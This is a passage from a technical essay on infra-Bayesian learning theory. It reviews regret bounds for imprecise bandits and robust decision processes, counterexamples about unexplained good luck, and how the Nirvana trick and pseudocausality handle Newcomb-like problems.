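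The class can be infinite for both kinds of law. If an agent can learn every finite subset of a countable class, it can learn the whole class by considering more laws as its horizon grows. But learnability concerns only the limit as γ approaches 1, so a useful guarantee also has to bound how long learning takes.

### Traffic lights and the speed of learning

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives such limits for bandits with infinitely many actions. One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of trips on the cross road and the average number from the neighbourhood are both constant, and the algorithm has to learn them. It can't predict how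 the neighbourhood's trips will divide between beach and cinema, because this may depend on the weather, the films or the lights.

If a light is red for r seconds and green for g seconds, a driver meets a red light with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 seconds on average. The mean wait is therefore

r² / (2(r + g)).

Suppose 1,000 drivers leave the neighbourhood and another 1,000 use the cross road, passing both intersections. If every light is red for 30 seconds and green for 30, the total wait is 22,500 seconds, however the neighbourhood drivers divide between the beach and the cinema. If the red light instead lasts 20 seconds on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, with the same 60-second cycle, the total falls to 20,000 seconds when all the neighbourhood drivers go to the beach, but rises to 30,000 when they all go to the cinema. The even timing therefore has the lower worst-case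 total.

Neither standard theory fits this example. Stochastic bandit theory assumes that each action has a fixed distribution of results, or at least a fixed average. Adversarial bandit theory can handle changing results, but with infinitely many actions it requires the reward to depend on the action in a regular way. That condition may fail here, because the drivers might all switch destination once a red light lasts longer than some threshold.

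Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of the hypotheses that its observations haven't ruled out. It finds the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best action repeatedly. If the rewards are as good as promised, the agent does well. If they aren't, the average outcome eventually lets it discard a large part of the set, and it chooses again. Over N rounds, its regret is at most roughly

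(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N,

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and a term that barely grows with N. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent equations in each law. R is large when small changes in a hypothesis are hard to detect under some actions. S is small when a law's set of possible outcomes meets the boundary of the whole outcome space at a shallow angle. Kosoy also proved lower bounds showing that some dependence on R, S and D_Z is unavoidable.

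Average regret over N rounds falls as 1/√N, as it does for ordinary bandits, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. If the gap between good and bad actions is large enough, total regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N.

To get these bounds, Kosoy had to restrict the laws to equations about average outcomes. A law can state that an average equals 0.6 but not that it is at least 0.6. She showed that this restriction is hard to remove. For a family of laws that approach inequalities in D dimensions, every algorithm has regret that can grow about as fast as

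N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)).

With D = 11, this is N^0.8. At that rate, cutting the regret per round to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds. With D = 101, it takes 10⁵⁰ times as many.

This is a serious limitation, because many natural partial descriptions are inequalities, like the earlier law under which a lever pays between 50% and 60% of the time. Inequalities cause no such trouble when there are only two levers, but with a continuous range of actions, a family of inequality laws can be infeasible to learn in practice even if it is learnable in principle.

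### A market of partial models

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) allow each model to assign any closed convex set of distributions to each decision. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, a specialist academic conference. A decision can be a single action or a policy for a whole episode, so the framework covers some reinforcement learning problems. Regret over T decisions is again the total shortfall from the best guarantee, and G(M) is the highest reward per decision that an agent can guarantee under model M. An agent with low regret on several true models earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee among them.

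To find out which classes are learnable, Appel and Kosoy adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, a quantity from earlier work by Dylan Foster and colleagues on ordinary models. An agent that doesn't know which model is true should choose actions that either earn a high reward or reveal a lot. The coefficient measures how well it can do this. Let E be the agent's current estimate of what each action leads to, and let p be a random choice among actions. One version of the coefficient is

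min over p of max over M of [G(M) − (reward of p under E) − k × (distance from E to M under p)],

where the reward and the distance are averages over the actions that p selects, and k is the value the agent places on information. A low coefficient means that the agent has a choice p for which any model promising much more reward would also predict clearly different observations. The agent would then soon find out whether that model was wrong. The "fuzzy" coefficient in the main theorems amounts to using the most favourable k for a given tolerance ε.

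This formula measures distance in only one direction, from the estimate to the true model. Suppose that under the true model, a lever pays at least 70% of the time. Estimates of 80% and 90% are both at distance zero from this model because both are consistent with it, even if the lever actually pays 80% of the time. An agent could therefore make estimates that fit the true model perfectly and still expect too much reward, which can't happen with ordinary models.

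Appel and Kosoy solve this with an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor that makes money if the model is true and the market's estimate strays too far from it. Another bettor makes money when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore profit forever, so both kinds of error stay small. Byrnes had preferred market-like models to infra-Bayesianism, but the two can be combined.

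With n models and an allowed failure probability of δ, the total estimation error is at most ln(2n/δ). For δ = 1%, this is about 19 with a million models and about 33 with a trillion. An agent therefore needs little extra data to consider many more partial descriptions, although the market must keep a bettor for each one. If the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a regret bound.

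Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two cases. For the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, the new bound grows with D_Z instead of D_Z², which makes it ten times smaller when the hypothesis space has ten dimensions. The other case is a robust Markov decision process, where the agent sees the state and Murphy chooses each transition from a convex set. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T episodes, the regret is at most about

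H × √(S³AT),

again without constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

Even this bound can take many episodes to become useful. For 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps, H√(S³A) is about 1,265. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the bound is informative only after 1.6 million episodes, and it guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 160 million. The actual regret may be far lower, since worst-case bounds are often loose. But a ten-state problem is tiny compared with the paper's motivating examples of robots, cars and stock portfolios.

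### How much a law has to explain

The guarantees apply only to laws that are true of the environment, but an agent can always include a law of total ignorance, which allows any observations. Adding this law rules out the flaw in the earlier agent, which learned every bandit but kept playing the costly action Y as long as its observations alternated. That agent's loss depended only on its actions. Under total ignorance, Murphy could produce the alternating sequence for ever and make the agent lose 1 at every step, while an agent that always played X would lose nothing. The flawed policy would therefore have a regret of 1. The same argument applies to any other sequence of observations.

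The flaw can return if the agent also cares about what it observes. In Matolcsi's version, each observation of 1 costs the agent 10 and each 0 costs nothing, while Y still costs 1 more than X. The agent's actions don't affect its observations. It plays Y as long as the observations match the square-free sequence, which has a 0 at every position divisible by a square larger than 1 and a 1 everywhere else. About 60.8% of the sequence consists of 1s, so an agent with this flaw loses

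6.08 + 1 = 7.08

a step if the environment produces the sequence.

The law of total ignorance no longer rules this out. If Murphy can produce any observations, he does the most harm by showing a 1 every time, which makes the agent lose 10 a step. He would do less harm by tricking the agent into losing 1 instead. The flaw therefore has almost no effect on the worst case, and a policy with the flaw can still have low regret.

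Now add a law under which every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 and Murphy controls the rest. It is true of the square-free sequence, but far simpler. Murphy can now show a 1 at only

1 − 1/4 − 1/9 + 1/36 = 2/3

of the positions, so an agent that always plays X loses at most 6.67 a step. If the agent has the flaw, Murphy can produce the square-free sequence instead. This costs him about 0.59 a step, because he shows fewer 1s than he could, but he gains 1 by getting the agent to play Y. The flawed agent loses 7.08, so its regret is at least 0.41 a step however long it lives. An agent that learns this law can't have the flaw, even though none of its laws describes the whole sequence.

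In general, let W be the worst average loss that a true law allows under the best policy, and let E be what that policy would actually lose in the environment. The difference W − E is good luck that the law doesn't explain. A law rules out a mistake that costs d a step whenever

W − E < d.

A law about every fourth position alone would not be enough here, because it leaves 1.42 a step unexplained.

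How detailed the law has to be also depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent loses 100 for each 1 instead of 10. The law about every fourth and ninth position then leaves 5.9 a step unexplained, far more than the agent loses by the mistake. To bring the difference below 1, a law of the same kind has to fix the positions divisible by the squares of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. This means keeping track of a cycle of about 260 billion positions, compared with 36 for the original law. Other kinds of law might achieve the same with less to keep track of, for example by limiting the number of 1s in each long block.

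According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a fairly small class of laws might come close enough to every environment the agent is likely to meet, without describing any of them completely. He considered this promising, but nobody had shown which laws would be enough, or even defined precisely which environments an agent is "likely to meet".

### False promises and a hot stove

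An agent that follows the best policy for its prior can still fall for the Morse-code messages that fooled the Bayesian. Suppose its prior favours laws that require Murphy to send a message promising many 0s in return for playing Y, and then to keep the promise. No other law with much weight requires such messages. When such a message arrives, the agent can reason that a Murphy who was free to choose would have shown it 1s instead. It therefore takes the message as evidence that Murphy has to keep the promise, so it plays Y, and it does so again after each broken promise.

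A law that explained most of the 0s in the messages would help only if it were quite accurate. If the agent complies for the first 18% of its effective lifetime, as the Bayesian did, its discounted loss from playing Y is only about 0.16. A regret guarantee rules out this compliance only if some law leaves less than 0.16 of good luck unexplained. A more natural prior that favours simple laws might also solve the problem. But Matolcsi points out that such a prior might equally protect an ordinary Bayesian, so the example gives infra-Bayesianism no clear advantage.

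His other example is an agent that has learned from often touching a hot stove the law that the stove burns, but has no law about the rest of its life. One day it is raining and the agent stubs its toe, which is no worse than it expected from Murphy. Then the rain stops. Murphy might have stopped it to trick the agent into burning itself, so a policy with low regret still has to avoid the stove. Then the agent finds a coin in its pocket. If the coin and the sunshine together outweigh the harm of the burn, Murphy could not gain from this trick. The regret bound then places almost no limit on what the agent does next, and it may touch the stove.

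The unexplained good luck is now larger than the loss from the mistake. A natural fix is to add laws under which the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per step, for many values of c. An agent that was doing fairly well would learn a law with a low c. Little of its luck would then be unexplained, so it would have to stay away from the stove.

The difficulty is specifying the period over which Murphy must keep to the average. A law can use a fixed period, for example by requiring at least 35 good observations in every 100. But if good and bad observations come in longer and longer runs, every such law eventually turns out to be false. One could instead take the average over the agent's whole discounted life, but the law would then depend on γ, and learnability requires the laws to stay fixed while γ approaches 1.

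Matolcsi shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose that under some law the stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. Testing this law takes half the agent's effective lifetime whatever the value of γ: 500 burns out of about 1,000 steps when γ = 0.999, and 5,000 out of about 10,000 when γ = 0.9999. If the number of burns were instead fixed at 10,000 for every γ, an agent with a long enough life could test the law in a small fraction of it.

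A law could also limit the running average at every step after some fixed step N, without mentioning γ. This would cover a world in which the average settles down. But a law that enforces such a limit needs unlimited memory of past losses, so Kosoy's theorem about finitely many states doesn't apply. And if the average never settles down, the law may still leave much of the luck unexplained.

### Would a sensible agent touch the stove?

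Kosoy accepted that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but doubted that a natural algorithm would do it. An algorithm like IUCB picks a hypothesis that seems plausible given its observations and follows the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made touching it worthwhile. This is a reasonable defence of particular algorithms, but supporters of the theory had not accepted it when the alternating sequence fooled a classical learner. If they can appeal to natural algorithms, defenders of classical reinforcement learning can too.

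Kosoy also looked for a stricter requirement than low regret and considered policies that are "robustly optimal", which roughly means that they also do their best after events that a worst-case Murphy would never have caused. In her test case, observation p adds no loss and q adds 1, while action a adds none and b adds 0.1. Under total ignorance, always playing a is optimal. Playing b just after seeing p and a otherwise is also optimal, because in the worst case the agent never sees p, but only the first policy is robustly optimal.

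However, a more specific law can also be true, and it may call for a different policy. For example, if playing b after seeing p makes p more likely to appear again, the second policy could be the right one. In general no policy is best under both a law and a more specific version of it, so an agent can't be required to find the robustly optimal policy for every true law. Kosoy tried requiring only that the agent settle on a robustly optimal policy for some more specific version of each true law. This again allows the second policy, because it is robustly optimal for some of these more specific laws.

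She then replaced total ignorance with a law under which the agent's actions have no effect on its observations. Always playing a is the only robustly optimal policy for this law and for every more specific version of it. But to write the law as an infra-POMDP, she had to limit what Murphy can see. She was not sure the requirement could always be met, but guessed that it could if the agent could make random choices hidden from Murphy. Hiding these choices would remove at least some of the theory's ability to represent Newcomb-like problems, where a predictor may know the agent's policy completely.

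Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. With a rich enough prior, there is always some law under which touching it has a hidden benefit, so the agent can never stop exploring. Only an agent with a perfect model, which would never be surprised by good luck, could stop.

Matolcsi agreed that some exploration is unavoidable, but thought his example showed something different, because his agent had already explored the stove and been burned many times. He found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that it would stay away. How often the agent touches the stove also matters. Ordinary exploration can become so rare that the average loss from it goes to zero. But an agent that touches the stove after every lucky day may keep burning itself at the same rate forever. A regret bound allows this if its laws leave enough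 luck unexplained.

### What the theorems leave open

Most of these results assume there are no traps. In a bandit, earlier actions don't change which outcomes a law allows later. In a communicating infra-POMDP, the agent can always get back to where it was. In the episodic setting of Appel and Kosoy, each new episode returns the agent to the starting state. The learning rates in the 2025 paper therefore don't cover irreversible failures, such as a robot falling down the stairs and being unable to recover.

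The theorems also cover only how much data an agent needs, and the analysis of IUCB ignores the computation time of each step. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for robust decision processes is not computationally efficient, and leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret that grows as √T. An efficient algorithm achieves this rate in a closely related game, but it needs to observe the opponent's moves. In infra-Bayesianism, the opponent represents whatever the agent can't model, so it would be unnatural to assume that the agent can observe the opponent's moves.

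Matolcsi concluded in 2023 that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. Part of that conclusion is now out of date, because the two later works give definite rates where he had only limits, and largely settle which classes of partial models can be learned at a reasonable rate. But he had set rates aside because his examples didn't depend on them. A policy can meet the 2025 bounds and still touch the stove if its true laws explain too little of how well it has done.

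Very few people have worked on these problems, and Kosoy and Appel produced most of the results. Kosoy wrote in 2024 that she had "only scratched the surface" of learning theory with imprecise probability. So small a group has not found an efficient algorithm in a few years, but this is weak evidence that none exists, and more mathematicians might well find one. It is less clear that they could find a class of laws rich enough to protect an agent and small enough for it to use. That depends partly on which regularities real environments contain, and Matolcsi doubted that theory alone could answer this.

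## Newcomb-like problems: solved or restated

So far Murphy has stood for the parts of the world that an agent cannot model, but Appel and Kosoy also use him to represent a predictor who knows the agent's policy. This is one of the theory's better-received ideas. Matolcsi, who criticised much else, thought infra-Bayesianism was well equipped for Newcomb-like problems, although he doubted that they matter much for alignment. Other readers suspect that the theory recommends one-boxing only because its designers built it to.

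### How ordinary learners go wrong

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars as a practical example. Suppose a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which days are which. The careful days will probably look better, because fewer accidents make up for slower journeys. But if the car always drives carefully, other drivers find out and start cutting in front of it. The result of a careful manoeuvre then depends on the car's policy as well as the manoeuvre.

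Their results concern value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5, so the average rewards are

one box: 10p

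both boxes: 10p + 5

the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, so it takes both more often. This lowers p, and the predictor fills the box less often. If the learner keeps exploring, the only policy it can settle on is always taking both boxes, which earns 5.

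Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward for an agent that follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, since an agent with that policy would get nothing by taking only one. Always taking one box is not, because an agent with that policy could get 15 instead of 10 by taking both. They proved that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually chooses only the actions it estimates to be best, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy.

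A learner may also fail to converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already chosen a city by predicting the agent's policy. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flip a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. But a learner that nearly always takes whichever action looks best never mixes the two evenly. If it favours Damascus, Death goes there and Aleppo starts to look better. Once the learner switches to Aleppo, Death goes there instead, and Damascus looks better again.

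Learners that shift their probabilities gradually can do better. In a version of the problem with unequal payoffs, they usually found the best mixture if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these learners cannot converge.

The failure in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If it predicts the agent's actual choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee, the problem becomes an ordinary environment in which one-boxing pays more. A value-based learner can then learn to one-box by trial and error.

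### Sending contradictions to Nirvana

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't know what Omega has predicted, so it treats the prediction as Murphy's choice. In Newcomb's problem, this gives two environments, one with the opaque box full and one with it empty. Taking only the opaque box could then pay nothing, whereas taking both boxes pays at least $1,000. A worst-case reasoner with no further information would therefore take both.

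But two of the four combinations contradict the assumption that Omega is always right. If the box is full, Omega predicted one-boxing, so the agent cannot take both boxes. If the box is empty, the agent cannot take only one. The Nirvana trick assigns unlimited reward to these combinations:

| Agent's choice | Box full | Box empty | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
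| Both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never picks a combination with unlimited reward. This means he has to leave the opaque box full if the agent takes only that box, but can leave it empty if the agent takes both. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

Appel and Kosoy give the general recipe in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of their 2020 posts. For each policy the agent might follow, they build an environment in which the predictor has assumed that policy. If the agent departs from the assumed policy, the game ends in Nirvana. Each environment is ordinary, because its observations depend only on what has happened so far. The dependence on the agent's policy comes from Murphy, who has to choose an environment whose assumption the agent won't contradict.

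An agent that could reach Nirvana might ignore everything else to get there. Appel and Kosoy prevent this by requiring that, whatever policy the agent follows, Murphy has at least one way to keep it out of Nirvana.

Appel and Kosoy also require that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. If an agent plays Newcomb's problem forever, Omega may fill today's box on the condition that the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not on the condition that it will do so forever, because a single change a billion rounds from now could then empty today's box. They need this requirement to prove that a best policy exists.

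### When the contradiction never comes to light

The trick can fail if both boxes are transparent. Suppose Omega, still a perfect predictor, puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. The agent now needs a plan for a full box and a plan for an empty one, so it has four possible policies.

Suppose the agent would take both boxes if the second were empty but only one if it were full. Omega should fill the box, and the agent should get the million. But Murphy can choose the environment in which Omega has predicted that the agent would take both boxes either way. The box is then empty, and the agent takes both, as predicted. Omega was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it cannot contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana, and it leaves with $1,000.

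Murphy can do the same to an agent that would always take one box:

| If empty | If full | Worst case with Nirvana | What Omega would pay |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| one box | one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | $0 | $0 |
| both boxes | one box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The two policies that take both boxes when the second is empty tie for the best worst case. One would earn $1 million from the real Omega and the other only $1,000, but the agent has no reason to prefer either.

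A small chance of error solves the problem. Suppose that when Omega predicts that the agent would take both boxes if the second were full, it still fills the box with probability ε. If Murphy makes this prediction about an agent that would take only one, the agent now has a chance of seeing a full box and proving Omega wrong. Its expected reward is

(1 − ε) × $1,000 + ε × unlimited,

which is unlimited for any ε above zero. Murphy therefore has to predict correctly, and the agent gets the million. An agent that would take both boxes from a full box gets an average of only $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000, or $11,000 if ε is 1%.

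This also shows why Appel and Kosoy made the reward unlimited. With an error rate of one in a million, a finite prize would have to be worth about a trillion dollars to stop Murphy from making the false prediction. They also considered replacing Nirvana with the maximum ordinary reward forever. This is mathematically cleaner and fits learning theory better, but it works only if a false prediction has a reasonable chance of being detected fairly soon.

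A condition called pseudocausality separates the two versions of the transparent problem. In the formulation Gelb uses, a Newcomb-like problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy π* such that any policy that never visibly departs from π* is also a best policy. A policy π never visibly departs from π* if π* would take the same actions in every history that can occur when the agent follows π and Omega predicts it correctly.

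The perfect-predictor version is not pseudocausal. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty second box. An optimal policy could also take both boxes when the second is empty and differ only when it is full, yet it earns $999,000 more. If Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake, the two policies differ in a situation that can occur, and the problem becomes pseudocausal.

The condition allows some influence from events that never happen. Suppose Omega instead leaves the second box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Omega then always fills the box, and the agent gets $1,001,000. The agent profits from what it would do on seeing an empty box, even though it never sees one. This problem is still pseudocausal, because if Murphy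 tried to leave the box empty, the agent would take only that box and prove the prediction wrong.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* offers two repairs for the case that fails. One makes the agent occasionally do the opposite of what it intends, so that it sees both full and empty boxes. The other assigns the contradiction an infinitely small but nonzero probability, which is enough to deter Murphy when the reward is unlimited.

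### Paying the mugger

In the standard Newcomb problem, an infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential decision theorist, but the two choose differently in counterfactual mugging. There, Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

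Suppose the coin lands heads. An evidential decision theorist has already learned this, so paying means losing $100 and refusing means losing nothing. It refuses, and so does a causal decision theorist. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

The infra-Bayesian agent considers two environments, one where Omega has predicted that it will pay and one where Omega has predicted that it will refuse. If the agent's policy is to pay, Murphy cannot choose the second environment, because the coin will land heads half the time and the agent will then contradict the prediction. The policy therefore guarantees an average of $4,950. If the agent's policy is to refuse, Murphy chooses the environment with that prediction and the agent gets nothing, so the agent decides to pay.

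The agent still pays after seeing heads, because its updated beliefs include an offset for what it would have received after tails. In the environment where Omega expects payment, the offset is half of $10,000, or $5,000, and paying subtracts half of $100, so the total is still $4,950. The same mechanism made the agent keep its bet on black in the urn example. Paying is rational only if an agent should care about a branch it knows did not happen, which many people will find harder to accept here than in the urn example.

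The problem is pseudocausal because heads can come up whatever the agent's policy is. So if Omega wrongly predicts what the agent does after heads, there is some chance that the agent will expose the error.

### Missing probability in place of Nirvana

In December 2025, Gelb published a treatment of these problems that needs no infinite reward. It uses "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. If an agent acts against the prediction built into its environment, that branch stops and its probability disappears.

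A hypothesis is now a set of contributions, and its expected loss is

max over θ in the set of Σ θ(x)L(x),

where θ(x) is the weight of outcome x and L(x) is its loss, between 0 and 1. A branch that has disappeared adds nothing to the sum. Since Murphy wants a high loss, he gains nothing from branches that end in contradiction.

Gelb applies this to the XOR blackmail problem. There is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the agent will do. He writes a letter claiming that either there are no termites and the agent will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. He sends it only if the claim is true.

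An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying does not affect the termites. An agent whose policy is to pay loses an average of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

while an agent whose policy is to refuse loses only $10,000.

Murphy cannot change this ranking by making a false prediction. Suppose the agent's policy is to pay and Murphy has the blackmailer predict a refusal. The letter then arrives only if there are termites. When it arrives, the agent pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that branch disappears along with its million-dollar loss. The remaining 99% of the probability has no loss, so Murphy does better to predict correctly. If the agent's policy is to refuse and Murphy has the blackmailer predict payment, 99% of the probability disappears. The other 1% still has termites, so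 the average loss is again $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore refuses, as a causal decision theorist would. The same rule gives the same answer as evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but a different answer from both theories in the mugger's case.

Without an infinite reward, however, a small chance of contradiction no longer immediately deters Murphy. In the noisy transparent problem, Gelb rescales the payoffs so that $1,001,000 is a loss of 0 and no money is a loss of 1. A payoff of $1,000 is then a loss of about 0.999, and $1,000,000 a loss of about 0.001. If ε is 1%, Murphy can make a false prediction about an agent that would take one box when it sees that the box is full, and lose only 1% of the probability. The agent's expected loss is 0.989, the same as if it always took both boxes.

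Repeated play solves this. Once a contradiction occurs, the later episodes in that branch disappear too. If Murphy makes the false prediction in each of n episodes, the agent's average loss is

0.999 × 0.99ⁿ.

This is about 0.37 for 100 episodes and less than 0.01 for 500. In a long enough game, Murphy has to predict correctly most of the time, and the agent's average loss approaches 0.001. An agent that would always take both boxes never contradicts the prediction, so its loss stays at 0.989.

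Gelb's theorem generalises this result to every pseudocausal problem with a fixed number of steps per episode. As γ approaches 1, the best loss the agent can guarantee against Murphy approaches the best loss possible in the original problem. Any family of policies that becomes optimal against Murphy also becomes optimal in the original problem.

The first half of the proof is that the agent can't guarantee a lower loss than the original problem allows, because Murphy can always predict correctly. For the other half, suppose the agent follows the policy π* from the definition of pseudocausality in every episode. To cause more loss than a correct prediction would, Murphy has to risk a contradiction. There are only finitely many predictions, so there is some r below 1 such that at most a fraction r of the probability survives each episode in which he does this. After m such episodes, at most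 rᵐ of the probability is left. The extra loss is small when m is large because little probability remains, and small when m is small because the episodes carry little weight in the agent's discounted loss. With r = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 per episode, it is at most about 0.005, whatever m is.

These policies don't randomise, so the theorem does not solve Death in Damascus. An agent restricted to choosing a city outright will always meet Death. It could do better only if the designer included flipping a coin that Death cannot predict among its actions.

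### "We just got out what we put in"

A commenter on Matolcsi's review asked why anyone would add impossible cases with infinite value for Murphy to ignore, instead of simply crossing them out. In the commenter's view, adding them makes it look as if the theory has resolved a difficult decision problem when "we just got out what we put in". If the commenter is right, the failure in transparent Newcomb is not an exception, because it shows that the trick only returns the assumptions put into it.

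For the standard Newcomb problem, this is correct. Removing the table's two contradictory cells leaves only a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Gelb's version effectively removes them, and Gelb notes that the resulting law is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box leads to a full box and taking both leads to an empty one. Anyone who describes the problem that way has already decided against the causal theorist, who insists that the contents of the box are fixed before the choice.

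The objection is weaker for the other problems. The designer adds the same rule each time, that the agent cannot contradict a correct prediction, and the best policy follows from the theory. The designer does not have to specify separately that the agent should pay the mugger and refuse the blackmailer. However, someone still has to decide that the agent should compare policies rather than actions. Much of the result depends on that decision, which comes from updateless decision theory. Appel and Kosoy say in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* that they were trying to replicate that theory's behaviour.

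Kosoy replied that Nirvana was a detail, since one could let impossible branches vanish instead, as Gelb later did. Mainly, she argued that the commenter was judging the theory by the wrong test. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how its world works, in whatever form the theory uses, which she considers too artificial. She thinks the important question is what happens when a learning agent plays a Newcomb-like game repeatedly. A classical reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward, though she granted that it succeeds in the original Newcomb problem. An infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward if the game is pseudocausal.

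This is a better defence than the one-shot examples provide. Bell and colleagues show that the failure is real. An infra-Bayesian agent with the right law in its hypothesis class cannot keep taking both boxes and still have low regret. The law only has to specify how the predictions relate to the agent's policy and what follows from them, not how Omega's computer works. But the designer still has to supply the law, so the agent can learn whether somebody is predicting it in its present situation but does not discover that possibility for itself.

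Other kinds of learners can also succeed. Bell and colleagues point to earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of actions. These learners usually converge to the best policy they consider. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would try one-boxing and two-boxing for a while each, then keep the policy that earned more.

Kosoy accepts that one could treat each policy as an arm in a bandit problem and apply a standard bandit algorithm. She calls this blind trial and error, because it makes no use of regularities in the world. It is impractical for all but the smallest problems, because even a short game has far too many policies to try. A good infra-Bayesian algorithm would use what it learned from one policy to judge many others. When Kosoy replied to the commenter, nobody had proposed such an algorithm with a good regret bound for the laws that these problems need,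 although she thought it very likely that one exists. Aryal and colleagues have since run an infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb-like problems small enough that the number of policies is not an obstacle.

### Is it fair to exclude perfect predictors?

Every decision theory needs some limit on the problems it has to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. One can invent a problem that rewards this agent and punishes all others, but that does not make alphabetical choice rational. Kosoy thinks pseudocausality should be part of the test for whether a problem is fair.

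She argues that a learning agent should drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, and then act on the others. A problem that is not pseudocausal may require the agent to keep following a plan that made sense only under the hypothesis it has just refuted. She describes this as being "too updateless."

The argument is convincing for some problems. Suppose a light is always red, and Omega pays the agent only if it predicts that the agent would take one box after seeing a green light. An agent that saw green would have to conclude that it had been wrong about the light, and would then have good reason to rethink its whole plan, including its plan for the boxes. To earn Omega's money, it would have to commit to ignoring this reason.

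In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, a full box is impossible only for an agent that would take both boxes on seeing it. An agent that would take one box sees a full box every time, as its hypothesis predicts, and never has to follow a plan that the evidence has undermined. An agent could even learn the right policy by experience. If it tried each of the four policies for 100 episodes, and Omega predicted whichever one it was using, two of them would earn a million every time. The commenter similarly complained that a learning agent ought to be able to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy answered that there was probably an impossibility theorem, but she did not have one.

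Kosoy then corrected part of her argument. In a natural repeated version of the transparent problem, an agent based on infra-Bayesian physicalism would take one box, even though the problem is not pseudocausal. The physicalist agent departs from updateless decision theory elsewhere. For example, suppose the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it had pressed. The physicalist agent may take both boxes, because it doesn't regard a version that pressed the other button as itself. The line between fair and unfair problems therefore falls in different places in two versions of Kosoy's theory. This makes pseudocausality look more like the limit of what one formalism can handle than a general principle of rationality, though part of that limit is well justified.

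The restriction may matter little in practice, since real predictors make mistakes. Bell and colleagues note that even a predictor with access to an AI's source code may have to estimate the AI's behaviour by running it a number of times. But a very accurate predictor causes almost the same trouble as a perfect one. If the predictor's error rate is one in a million, Murphy could make the false prediction in 1,000 consecutive episodes and lose only about 0.1% of the probability. Over those episodes, the guarantee for taking one box when the box is full would be only about 0.001 better than that for taking both. An agent with a regret of 0.001 could therefore still choose the wrong policy. Gelb's theorem shows that the difference eventually becomes large, but this takes longer with a more accurate predictor.

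### The updateless Bayesian

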